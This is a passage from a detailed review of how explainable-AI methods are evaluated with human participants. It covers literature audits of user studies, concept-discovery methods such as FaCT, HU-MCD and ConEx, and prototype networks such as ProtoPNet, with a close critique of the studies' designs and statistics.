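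Suh and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that even if their search missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be only 7%. That seems a fair defence of their main point, that most papers never test their explanations on people, but the 0.7% figure itself then means little as an estimate.

### Which papers count

The 18,254 papers also range from those that introduce a new method to those in which, say, a hospital team runs an existing heat-map method on its own scans. All count equally if their abstracts mention explainable AI. The search misses a paper on "concept-based explanations of image classifiers" if its abstract never puts a word like "explainable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Suh and colleagues acknowledge that a refined search might produce a smaller, more relevant set.

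In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) started from a narrower set of papers, those from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 with a form of "explain" or "interpret" in the title. They kept the 312 that introduced a new explanation method. One in five of these evaluated the method with users. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look reasonable and may have been picked for that reason. The reviewers skipped appendices, so they will have missed any user study reported only there.

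The language-model survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues gives a figure in between. Of its 617 papers from machine-learning conferences, 11% claimed to include a user study, and another 4% claimed to simulate one without real participants. 56% claimed to test faithfulness, and 77% proposed a new method. The share with user studies ranged from 9% to 11% across six conference editions. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. The model answered 20 questions about each paper, so this check is weak evidence of its accuracy on user studies.

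| Review | Papers counted | Share with a human study |
|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mention explainable AI or a similar phrase | 0.7% (lower bound) |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability at three machine-learning conferences | 11% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduce a method at twelve conferences | about 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 237 with human-evaluation terms in the title or abstract | 54% |

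The choice of conferences may explain much of the gap between 20% and 11%, so the gap does not necessarily mean that researchers lost interest in user studies after 2020. Nauta and colleagues included CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and ACL, a language-processing conference. When Moshkovitz and colleagues applied their questions to smaller sets of 2025 papers from these two conferences, the shares were 19% at CVPR and 20% at ACL. Neither review covers the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

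Moshkovitz and colleagues do not report what share of papers on concept-based explanations had a user study, although their model labelled every paper for both. Of the 617 papers, about 191 concerned concepts and about 68 had a user study. The share is therefore at most 36%, which assumes that every user study tested concepts. If the user studies were spread evenly over topics, it would be 11%.

### What a user study can consist of

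All these counts record only whether a paper includes a user study, so even a very limited study counts. A recent example is *Concepts from Representations* (2026), which presents a way of turning a trained network into a concept bottleneck model. For the human evaluation, the researchers circulated a survey internally and received 39 responses. Each volunteer saw explanations produced by two of three methods and marked whether they agreed with three statements. Comparing methods was a strength of the survey, but agreement with a statement is an opinion, so this was closer to a test of plausibility than of understanding. The survey also used only images that the models had classified correctly, so it could not show whether the explanations help anyone notice a mistake.

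Suh and colleagues found weaker evaluations among the 128 papers they reviewed. Many amounted to a yes-or-no question about whether participants thought the method was explainable. Others had participants choose the more explainable of two explanations when the alternative to the paper's method was clearly worse, for example because it contained grammatical errors. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and many did not report the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers. That relationship matters because the researchers' colleagues have a reason to rate the method favorably.

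User studies often serve to promote a method. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps in 52 publications and found that in about half of the publications, the study was an add-on to a technical innovation. The people who designed those studies usually also wanted the method to do well.

In the broadest audit, Pičulin and colleagues report that most of the user studies in the 607 papers they reviewed lack reproducibility, a discussion of limitations, a comparison with a baseline, or placebo explanations. Without a baseline or a placebo, a study cannot show that the content of an explanation helped. In most of the studies, the participants and tasks also had little resemblance to real users and applications. Pičulin and colleagues conclude that the current state of user studies holds the field back, and they call for better studies and less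 reliance on functional evaluation.

### Who takes part

*Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications* (2024) reviews 77 user studies of decision-support systems, excluding systems that work with images. It includes only studies that compared at least two conditions, so its sample comes from the better-designed part of the literature. Even so, 43% of the studies lacked realism because they recruited lay people who were not the intended users, such as members of the public testing a system meant for doctors. Another 34% recruited expert users, and 23% recruited lay people for whom the system was intended.

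Studies with realistic participants tend to be small. The expert studies had 24 participants on average, and the smallest had two, while studies with lay people who were not the intended users averaged 165. A researcher with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between a large sample of lay people and a small sample of intended users.

Peters and Carman found no reason for the number of participants in 88% of the 220 papers, even though they accepted a rule of thumb or a tight budget as a reason. Among the 126 purely quantitative papers, 88% reported no power analysis, which calculates before a study how many participants it needs to detect an effect of a given size. Without one, a finding of "no difference" is hard to interpret, because the explanation may have had no effect or the sample may have been too small to detect one.

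Peters and Carman also found that 68% of the papers drew conclusions about people or users in general. One example is "People prefer item-centric but not user-centric or socio-centric explanations," where they would write "participants preferred" instead. One broad sentence anywhere in the abstract, results, discussion or conclusion was enough for a paper to count, so the 68% partly measures writing habits.

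The link between broad conclusions and careless sampling is weaker than the two percentages suggest. Peters and Carman stress that 127 of the 150 papers with broad conclusions did not justify their sample size. But by their own totals, neither did 67 of the 70 papers with restricted conclusions, so papers with broad conclusions justified their sample size somewhat more often. The audit also found no statistically significant evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, but once 14 preprints were excluded, quantitative papers with broader conclusions did have larger samples.

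Their finding about participants' backgrounds seems more damaging. People with training in computer science or AI react differently to explanations, and may already know how to read a heat map or an importance score. Of the 152 papers that presented their participants as lay users, 70% contained no sign that the researchers had asked about such training. In many of those papers, the participants came from crowdsourcing websites and may not have been typical of the public.

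### What the studies measure

The choice of measure may matter as much as the choice of participants. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 97 papers with user studies from nine conferences over five years, including the human-computer interaction conferences that other reviews omit. Thirty-one papers measured trust. Twenty-two measured understanding through participants' own ratings, and 25 tested it objectively, for example through forward simulation. Some measured understanding both ways.

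Explanations made people feel they understood the model better, but had mixed effects on how well they did in objective tests of their understanding. A researcher who only asks participants whether an explanation helped is therefore likely to get a favourable answer, whatever an objective test would have shown.

Comparing studies is also difficult. Of the 73 papers reviewed in *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, only 19 used an evaluation framework that another paper in the sample also used. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, add that researchers tend to reuse questionable protocols from earlier papers. They attribute the confusing state of the findings to how quickly the field took up user studies, before it had clear guidelines.

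### What practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanation methods, ten of whom had worked with concept-based explanations. In a recent project, 44% said they had compared the explanations with expert knowledge to evaluate their correctness, and 35% said they had used a quantitative metric. Only 12% (four people) had run a user study. Another 15% had not evaluated correctness but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness in this way.

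The 12% may understate how often practitioners involve users, because the question was about correctness. A user study is poorly suited to establishing that, and some respondents may have run one for another purpose. Still, 44% of respondents did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 44% had found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users.

Despite this, 76% reported that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey. They also cite earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

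### Reasons for leaving people out

Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest, on anecdotal evidence, that machine-learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive. However, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) describes a study that cost only about $800 in total, with 125 participants recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid $12 an hour. A study with radiologists would cost far more and recruiting them would take longer, so cost is a better reason to avoid testing on experts than to avoid user studies altogether.

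Some objections to testing explanations on people are matters of principle, and Nauta and colleagues collect several of these. One is that participants favour simple explanations that fit their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the network more closely. This is a strong objection to asking people which explanation they like, but a weaker one to forward simulation, where a pleasing but false explanation should lead people to wrong predictions. Another is that small changes in a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than participants could test. Some researchers also worry that testing an idea too early may lead people to abandon it. These last two points are good reasons to begin with computed scores, but they do not justify skipping user tests once a method is finished.

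Others object that people are biased and that a representative sample is hard to find. Suh and colleagues reply that the datasets researchers use to measure accuracy have the same problems. ImageNet, for example, contains human biases and may not match the setting in which someone will use the model, yet researchers use it and discuss its limits.

Some work does not need a user study. When scientists use explanations to discover a principle in their own field, experts can check the principle directly. Moshkovitz and colleagues direct their criticism at methods that are claimed to be useful to someone, and exempt research on the insides of networks done only for scientific understanding. This exemption probably covers some of the sparse autoencoder papers that they count as concept-based, and those papers would not be at fault for rarely including user studies.

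Of the reasons researchers give for not testing explanations on people, the most important for a report on concepts is that the model is explainable by design. Suh and colleagues found this claim among the 109 papers that used human-evaluation terms but had no human evaluation. The argument is that anyone can see how a model works if it computes its output from understandable parts, so it needs no test with people. If this were right, a large part of the field would not need such tests, since half of the 617 papers surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction.

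The claim fails first on faithfulness, because concept bottleneck models can leak. Moshkovitz and colleagues are therefore too generous when they write that such models are faithful by construction. Even if the concepts leaked nothing and the arithmetic were exact, a person would still have to understand what the concepts stand for, and the design cannot guarantee that. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal whose arrival the sender cannot confirm by inspecting the transmitter. They give the same reply to researchers who consider an explanation obviously clear because it is short or in plain language, since even a brief text in one's native language can be confusing.

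Some of the papers without a human evaluation had built their models together with experts. Suh and colleagues agree that this makes an explanation more likely to be meaningful to its audience. They still ask for a test, citing earlier work in which domain experts were vastly overconfident about how well they understood methods they had helped design.

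## Can people tell what a concept stands for?

When a sparse autoencoder or a method such as CRAFT finds a concept in a network, the concept has no name. Researchers usually show people the images that activate it most strongly, often with a heat map on each, and viewers have to work out what the images have in common. If they can't, or if they disagree, telling them that the concept contributed 2.0 to a logit is of little use, even if the figure is exact.

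Researchers test this step with four kinds of task. In a rating task, participants rate how clearly a concept's images show a single thing, usually from 1 to 5. The task is quick, but it has no wrong answers, so someone who sees the wrong pattern can give the same high score as someone who sees the right one. In a naming task, participants describe the concept in one or two words. To measure agreement, researchers typically use a language model to turn each name into a list of numbers and compute the cosine similarity of the lists, which is close to 1 for names with nearly the same meaning.

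Matching and intruder tasks have right answers. In a matching task, participants see a new image and choose which of several concepts it belongs to, or see a concept and choose the new image that fits it. In an intruder task, they pick out the one image in a set that does not activate the same concept as the others. With five options, random guessing would be right 20% of the time in either task. Ghorbani and colleagues used an intruder test as early as 2019 to check the concepts that ACE found.

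Both tasks are harder when the wrong options resemble the right one. Telling wheels from faces is easier than telling the wheels of a bus from the wheels of a lorry, so a score of 70% means little unless the reader knows what the wrong options were.

### Ratings of FaCT's concepts

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used a rating task to evaluate FaCT, their network with a built-in sparse autoencoder. They randomly drew 100 concepts from an early layer and 100 from a late one. For comparison, they drew 30 early and 30 late channels (a layer's own units) from a B-cos network. For each concept or channel, participants saw the ten images that activated it most, with heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable and consistent it was.

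To test whether the heat maps helped, the researchers also made a second version of each FaCT concept with the same ten images but no heat maps. This made 460 questions (two for each of the 200 concepts and one for each of the 60 channels), which they divided into ten groups of 46. They randomly assigned 38 volunteers to the groups and made sure that nobody saw both versions of the same concept. The volunteers gave 38 × 46 = 1,748 ratings, so each score comes from about four people (3.8 on average).

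Participants rated FaCT's concepts far higher than the channels in both layers. This result is fairly solid because it averages hundreds of ratings on each side and the researchers picked the concepts at random, although four raters are very few for judging a single concept. The channels were a weak baseline, however, because a single channel often responds to several unrelated patterns, which is the main reason for using a sparse autoencoder. The study included no concepts from CRAFT or any other discovery method.

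### How much did the heat maps help?

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that the heat maps raised the ratings on average, by about 0.5 points for early-layer concepts. This is plausible because ten photographs that each contain an upward curve may have nothing else in common, and viewers will probably miss the curve unless something marks it. However, the only plot of this comparison is limited to concepts that scored 2.5 or lower without heat maps. Selecting low-scoring concepts can produce an apparent gain even if heat maps have no effect.

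To see why, suppose that 100 concepts are equally clear, so each would score 3.0 if enough people rated it, and that heat maps make no difference. With only four raters per question, some concepts will get harsh raters and others generous ones. The figures below are invented.

| Number of concepts | Score without heat maps | Average score with heat maps, from new raters | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
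| 25 | 2.5 | 3.0 | +0.5 |
| 50 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 25 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |

Across all 100 concepts, the average change is zero, as it should be. But the concepts that first scored 2.5 or lower appear to improve by half a point with heat maps, because they had harsh raters the first time and ordinary ones the second. This is regression to the mean, which affects any group selected for low scores and then measured again. It is stronger when the first measurement is noisier.

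The effect is weaker for real concepts because they differ in clarity, so many of the low scorers really are unclear and will score low again. Suppose the true scores have a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and the average of four ratings has a typical chance error of 0.5. Concepts that score 2.5 or lower will then appear to gain about 0.3 points when they are rated again with heat maps, even if the heat maps do nothing.

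Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report an average increase of 0.5 for early-layer concepts but don't say whether the average covers all 100 or only the low scorers in the plot. If it covers only the low scorers, much of the increase could be an artefact of regression to the mean. If it covers all 100, regression to the mean cannot explain it, and half a point is a fair estimate of what heat maps add. Averaging over every concept would settle the question, as would using half of the raters to pick out the unclear concepts and the other half to measure the change.

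Some evidence suggests that heat maps did help. The gain was larger in the early layer than in the late one, even though the plot applies the same cut-off to both. The researchers also show the four early concepts that gained most, including a background pattern (+3.0) and the upward curve (+2.5). Choosing the largest gains also exaggerates them, but under the assumptions above, the largest of 100 chance differences would typically be about 1.8. Heat maps therefore probably helped people see at least a few concepts they had missed, though the size of the average benefit is uncertain.

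### Finding the intruder and matching images

Ratings don't show whether two people who both give a concept a 5 have the same thing in mind. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) combined the other three tasks in one study. Their network, LCBM, learns concepts during training without annotations. They compared it with BotCL, an earlier network of the same type. Each of 72 participants answered 18 questions, half about each network. In some questions, participants picked the intruder from five images. In others, they saw four images of a concept and chose which further image belonged with them, with wrong options taken from the network's other concepts. In the rest, they named the concept. Answering "none" in the intruder or matching task counted as a mistake.

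Participants did better with LCBM's concepts in all three tasks. Accuracy was up to 25% higher in the intruder task and up to 64% higher in the matching task, and the similarity of the names participants gave was up to 0.35 higher. These are the largest differences, so the typical advantage was smaller. Most participants were men, and most were in their twenties.

Intruder tests can count an answer as correct even when the participant has a different concept in mind from the one the network responds to. De Santis and colleagues note that participants could identify the intruder in one of the study's sample questions either as the only bird or as the only animal with a black coat. Picking it shows that a participant sees something in common among the other four images, but not whether they take the concept to be "mammals" or "pale fur". The naming questions are useful because they can reveal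 the difference.

Grobrügge and colleagues used a harder matching task for HU-MCD, in which all the options came from the same class. Participants saw a test image with one region highlighted, along with five concepts found for that class, each represented by its ten most typical examples. For a picture of a police van, the options might be five parts of police vans and their surroundings. The researchers recruited 41 people through Prolific and paid them £3 plus 3 pence per correct answer. Each person answered 15 questions, five for each of three methods. Participants also marked which concepts they could recognise and named those.

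*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, ICML 2026) repeats almost the same experiment with a newer method. 58 participants compared this method with ACE and MCD, on the same type of network and the same collection of photographs, ImageNet.

| Method | Correct matches, HU-MCD study | Correct matches, ConEx study | Recognisable concepts, HU-MCD study | Recognisable concepts, ConEx study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
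| ACE | 42.9% | 58.5% | 45.7% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 34.3% | 50.3% | 62.3% |
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | not tested | 67.1% | not tested |
| ConEx | not tested | 72.1% | not tested | 70.5% |

In both studies, the new method did much better. The results for MCD also show that it isn't enough to ask whether people recognise a concept. Participants recognised more of MCD's concepts than of ACE's, yet they matched fewer images to them. Grobrügge and colleagues found that the concepts MCD discovers for one class look very similar. If three concepts for "zebra" all show stripes, people will recognise each of them but be unable to tell which one a new patch of stripes belongs to. Names that different people gave to the same MCD concept had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.38 for names of different MCD concepts in the same class, so the names were almost interchangeable. For HU-MCD, the figures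 were 0.49 and 0.28.

ACE's score differs by nearly 16 percentage points between the two studies, even though the task was almost identical, apparently because the classes and participants were different. Methods can therefore be compared only if the same people judged them in the same study, so ConEx's higher score (72.1% against 70.2%) is not a good reason to rank it above HU-MCD.

The 20% chance rate may also be too low, because participants could select up to three of the five concepts, or none. If any selection that included the right concept counted as correct, someone choosing three at random would score 60%. Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants who scored below 20%. Someone who guesses a single option on all 15 questions has about a 40% chance of being excluded, so the rule removes unlucky guessers and raises the averages a little. Neither problem is likely to explain a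 27-point lead over ACE, because everyone answered questions about all three methods under the same rules.

The statistics in *ConEx* are harder to accept. In the HU-MCD study, ACE beat MCD by 12 points in the matching task, with a p-value of 0.029 (the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were in fact equally good). In the *ConEx* study, the gap was 24 points and there were more participants, which should have given a much smaller p-value, but it was 0.028. For recognisable concepts, the gap between ACE and MCD was 5 points in the HU-MCD study and 13 in *ConEx*, but the p-values are again nearly the same, at 0.377 and 0.355. Elisha and colleagues don't discuss the resemblance. Either the p-values or the percentages need checking against the raw answers, and until then the HU-MCD study is the better evidence.

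### Help from outside the network

HU-MCD and ConEx both rely on other models to make their concepts clear. HU-MCD cuts images into pieces with the Segment Anything Model, a tool for outlining objects. Grobrügge and colleagues attribute part of their success to this tool because its developers trained it on outlines annotated by people. Its segments tend to be things that people already recognise.

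ConEx goes further and starts from words, using a language model, GPT-4o, to list visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever. A segmentation model looks for these attributes in photographs, and ConEx discards those that the model rarely finds or that cover too little of the object. Only then does ConEx run the segments through the network under study. It defines the concept's direction as the difference between the network's average activations for "floppy ears" and for other attributes.

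This probably makes ConEx's concepts easy to match, since people and language models describe dogs in similar ways. But it also makes a high score weaker evidence about how the network classifies images. A network that classified dogs entirely by the grass behind them could be given the same attribute list and much the same image segments. In a further survey, participants rated ConEx's concept sets for ten classes on a 10-point scale, giving 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for how well the concepts corresponded to the class. Elisha and colleagues did not compare these ratings with any baseline, and the high rating for correspondence is unsurprising, since a language model's description of a golden retriever is likely to fit golden retrievers.

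### Random images and random names as controls

People are good at seeing patterns, including accidental ones. Five unrelated photographs may all have been taken outdoors or contain something round. A study can measure how often people see accidental patterns by mixing in sets of unrelated images. Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this in the largest of these studies, reported in *CFM*. CFM uses a sparse autoencoder to split CLIP's image representations into 8,192 concepts, each tied to particular patches of the image, and names them automatically.

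Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, five per concept, rated 908 of these concepts for consistency. For each concept, they saw the five images that activated it most, with the active regions marked. Another 92 questions were controls that used images and regions from unrelated concepts. Participants rated more than half of the real concepts mostly or completely consistent, and more than 80% of participants found the concepts at least somewhat consistent.

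The controls would have been a good baseline for these figures, but Wittenmayer and colleagues used them to filter participants. They removed anyone who had rated a control above 3, reasoning that these people had probably misunderstood the task or answered at random. Some surely had, but the filter also removed anyone who noticed an accidental pattern and said so. No control can score above 3 in the remaining data, so the controls no longer show how often people find consistency in unrelated images. The filter doesn't necessarily make CFM look better, since people who rate random images generously probably do the same for real concepts. A bigger limitation is that participants rated no other method's concepts, so their ratings can't show that CFM's are clearer.

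A second set of 1,000 questions tested CFM's automatic names for concepts. Participants described each concept in one or two words, and the researchers compared these descriptions with the automatic names. The automatic names were much closer to the descriptions than names drawn at random from CFM's own list, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. This is a low bar, because a name can be wrong in a way that matters and still be closer than a random one. For example, if people call a concept "wheel" and CFM calls it "truck", the automatic name is wrong but still closer than "violin". Wittenmayer and colleagues acknowledge that the naming could be improved.

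In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) also used random controls, but kept the results. Their method starts from a network trained with broad concepts, such as "contains vegetables". It uses sparse autoencoders to split each one into narrower concepts, such as "contains onions", and CLIP to name them. They asked 20 people two kinds of question about concepts found on ImageNet.

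One question was whether a narrow concept's name was an example of the broad concept's name, with random words from the same dictionary as controls. Participants agreed in 67.9% of cases, compared with 4.0% for the random words. The 67.9% includes 7.3% in which they said the two names meant the same thing, which should not count as a success for a method meant to split concepts. Excluding those cases leaves 60.6%. More importantly, the question involves no images, and participants could answer it without knowing anything about the network. The result shows that the names tend to fall under the right heading, as "onion" falls under "vegetable", but a narrow concept that responds to carrots could also be named "onion" and pass.

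Participants were also asked whether an image that the method had labelled with a narrow concept really showed what the concept's name described. They said yes in 54.8% of cases, no in 38.7%, and were unsure in the rest. For randomly chosen images, they said yes in only 0.9% of cases. Hill and colleagues stress this very large difference, but the 38.7% matters more to someone who has to rely on the names, who by this measure would find them wrong more than a third of the time. The concept may cover a mixture of things, or CLIP may have chosen a poor name for it, and the study can't separate the two explanations. A stricter control would have used the name of a neighbouring concept, such as "carrot" for images labelled "onion", since readers would have trouble noticing that kind of mistake.

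### What agreement on a concept shows

Suppose everyone who sees a concept's top ten images calls it "wheel", matches new wheels to it and spots the image without one. They have found a pattern in the images they saw, and they agree on it. That agreement matters because without it the explanation would mean different things to different readers.

But the images are a tiny and unusual sample. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues took FaCT's examples from ImageNet's 50,000 test images, so ten images are the 0.02% that activate the concept most strongly. The concept may also respond, less strongly, to plates and clock faces. De Santis and colleagues describe a similar concept in their own network. It appears to stand for trucks, judging by the images that activate it most, but it was also active for a photograph of a turtle. Participants who agreed that it meant "trucks" would have been wrong about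 that photograph.

In the CFM study, Wittenmayer and colleagues found that concepts that were active less often were slightly easier to rate as consistent and to name. They explain that the frequently active concepts are more general and so cover more varied images. Readers will also meet these general concepts most often in explanations.

A concept can also fail by staying inactive when its pattern is present. None of these studies tested this with people. Such a test would show participants photographs that contain wheels but do not activate the "wheel" concept, along with photographs that activate it weakly, and ask them to predict which are which. Intruder tests come closest, but their intruders come from other concepts and usually look different, so they reveal little about a concept's boundary.

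Even if people were right about every image, they would only know what activates the concept, not whether the network relies on it. Shuffling the importance scores of all the concepts in the HU-MCD study would not change any answers, as long as participants saw the same concepts. People also understood HU-MCD's concepts much better than MCD's, even though MCD does better on SURF when both methods use many concepts.

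Each concept in LCBM is either on or off, but its weight in the final sum depends on 128 additional numbers that the network computes from the image. De Santis and colleagues intend these numbers to capture details, such as the colour and size of a vehicle. Participants saw only the images that activate a concept, so they could agree that it means "vehicle" and still have no way of knowing that it counts for more when the vehicle is red.

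Recognisable concepts are still useful to someone who goes on to test them. For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a concept that shows human hands, presumably because many of the photographs show people holding frogs. Anyone can see that hands would be a bad reason to call something a frog. To find out whether the network uses the concept, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the hands from the images and checking whether the logit for "tailed frog" falls.

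A concept that people find unclear may still matter a great deal to the network, as FaCT's "always-on" concepts do. If these concepts only store an average, their top images have no pattern for people to find, and a low rating would be correct. Leaving such concepts out because people can't name them would make an explanation easier to read but hide part of what produced the logit.

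## Do people judge images similar in the way a network does?

A prototype network explains its output by pairing patches of the new photograph with stored patches. Suppose a network matches a bird's head to the stored head of a clay-coloured sparrow because both have a pale stripe, but the reader thinks they were matched because of the beak. The reader then has a wrong idea of what the network responded to, even though the explanation contained no error.

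*This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) requires the network to score two patches as similar if and only if a person would find them similar, and for the same reasons.

### From distance to similarity

ProtoPNet, the network that Chen and colleagues introduced, represents each patch as a list of at least 128 numbers and stores each prototype as a list of the same length. It adds up the squared differences between the two lists to get a squared distance, d², and converts this into a score:

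similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive number that keeps the score finite when the lists are identical. In an invented example with three numbers per list, the prototype is (0.6, 0.2, 0.9). The squared distance from the prototype is 0.01 for the patch (0.5, 0.2, 0.9) and 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 for the patch (0.6, 0.5, 0.8). With ε = 0.0001 and natural logarithms, the scores are as follows.

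| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 |

By the same formula, the clay-coloured sparrow's scores of 3.954 and 1.447 correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. When the match is close, a small change in distance can change the score a lot.

The formula does not depend on what people see in the two patches. During training, ProtoPNet learns to place at least one patch of each photograph near a prototype of the right class, and to keep all its patches away from the prototypes of other classes. It can use any feature that separates the classes, whether or not a person would notice it.

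### The same picture with a different score

Hoffmann and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. Their first experiment started with photographs in which the network made a sensible match, such as a bird's head to a stored head. They then changed the pixels by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255 to move the match elsewhere. The altered photograph looked the same to people and the network still named the right species, but it now matched the stored head to the bird's stomach, with an even higher score.

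They attempted this on 200 correctly classified photographs and counted an attempt as a success if it moved at least one of the five strongest matches. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with one network and 93.0% with another. Training the networks on perturbed images cut the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but lowered the networks' accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

This shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible resemblance. But it is little evidence of how often ordinary photographs get a high score without looking alike, since they don't contain noise designed to fool the network.

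In the second, more realistic experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of half the species as JPEG files, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. Compression leaves marks that people barely notice. The trained networks identified 80% to 82% of test photographs when the same species were compressed, but only 45% to 50% of the uncompressed originals. In the examples shown, similarity scores also fell sharply when the researchers removed the compression. The explanations had matched heads to heads but did not show that much of the score came from compression marks.

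Compressing random photographs of all species during training largely solved the accuracy problem and made the scores steadier, though not completely steady. But people can apply this remedy only if they suspect the compression marks are causing the problem, and the explanations give them no reason to suspect this.

### People's ratings in HIVE

To find out how people judge ordinary matches, Kim, Meister and colleagues ran 19 studies for *HIVE* (2022), each with 50 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They tested two heat-map methods and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and checks the photograph for one of them at each step. All four methods classified birds, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

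In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. For ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. Kim and colleagues attribute the acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But no group judged the predictions without explanations, so participants may have trusted the computer regardless of the explanations.

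In the distinction task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought correct. Kim and colleagues summarise their accuracy as about 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. That average includes photographs the network had misclassified, which the researchers used only with the heat-map methods. On those photographs, someone who read a faithful explanation perfectly would choose the network's answer and be marked wrong.

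The results for prototype networks are easier to interpret because they come only from correctly classified photographs, so the right species was also the network's choice. Participants chose it only 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, though both rates were better than chance.

Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matched region, on a scale from 1 to 4, without seeing the network's scores. For ProtoTree, their ratings were almost unrelated to the network's scores, with a correlation of 0.06.

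The evidence that ProtoPNet and people judge similarity differently is weaker than it appears. Kim and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task. They infer a gap from the lack of a *significant* negative correlation, so a negative correlation apparently means agreement, probably because rank 1 was the most similar prototype. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, match correlations of this size with ten data points, which suggests that the researchers compared the average ratings for ten ranks. If so, −0.52 is a fair amount of agreement that a larger sample might have confirmed.

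Participants seemed to understand how the networks reach a decision. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, they rated the similarity of ProtoPNet's prototypes 2.9 on average when they thought the class was correct and about 2 when they thought it was wrong. They applied the network's rule of choosing the class with the most similar prototypes, but used their own idea of similarity.

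Finally, Kim and colleagues asked participants how accurate a network without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it to one with explanations. On average, participants wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, 8.2 points for a supermarket checkout and 10.9 points for a self-driving car. The question was hypothetical, and the explanations participants valued had often failed to lead them to the right answer.

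### Showing people the scores

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, raised several objections to HIVE. HIVE covered only two prototype networks and one set of images, and it used a four-point scale that people may interpret differently. It marked prototypes with rectangles, which can include parts of the bird that the network did not respond to. It also grouped the prototypes by class and hid their scores, although the network uses the scores to decide. They also objected that lay participants don't know the 200 species. That seems less fair, because Kim and colleagues chose birds to stop people from relying on what they already knew.

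Davoodi and colleagues tested six prototype networks and ACE, the concept-discovery method, on images of birds, cars, and a mixture of cats, dogs and their relatives. They outlined the responsive regions exactly. Participants, who first had to pass a qualification test, chose between two options instead of rating on a scale, and some versions also offered "both" and "none".

In the first experiment, participants judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of the animal or car. In the second, they judged whether a prototype and the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same thing. In the third, they saw the ten strongest prototypes for a photograph and guessed which class the network had chosen. The figures for the first two experiments come from the versions with "both" and "none".

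| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match judged similar | Network's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

Even for TesNet, whose prototypes were almost all acceptable, participants judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar. So the network can still match a prototype that people recognise to regions where they see something else.

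The instructions may have made these percentages too low. They told participants to select the pair that was *closer* than the other, and to answer "both" if both were similar. Someone who saw two good matches, one slightly better, could reasonably have chosen only the better one. The study also had no benchmark, such as matches chosen by people, to show how high a score was achievable. But the wording was the same for every method, and the low figures are consistent with those for ProtoTree in HIVE.

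The third experiment seems to contradict the second, since participants guessed ProtoPNet's choice 96% of the time even though most of its matches looked wrong to them. They probably did so well because each prototype came with a class number and a confidence score, scaled so that the strongest match had 100%. Participants could therefore find the answer by comparing the scores for each class, without looking at the pictures.

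When HIVE's participants had only the pictures, they picked ProtoPNet's choice 54.5% of the time. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the scores add. A placebo version of the third experiment, with the same numbers next to unrelated pictures, would show whether the pictures contribute anything. The results so far suggest that people can follow ProtoPNet's arithmetic, but not that they understand why two patches get a high score.

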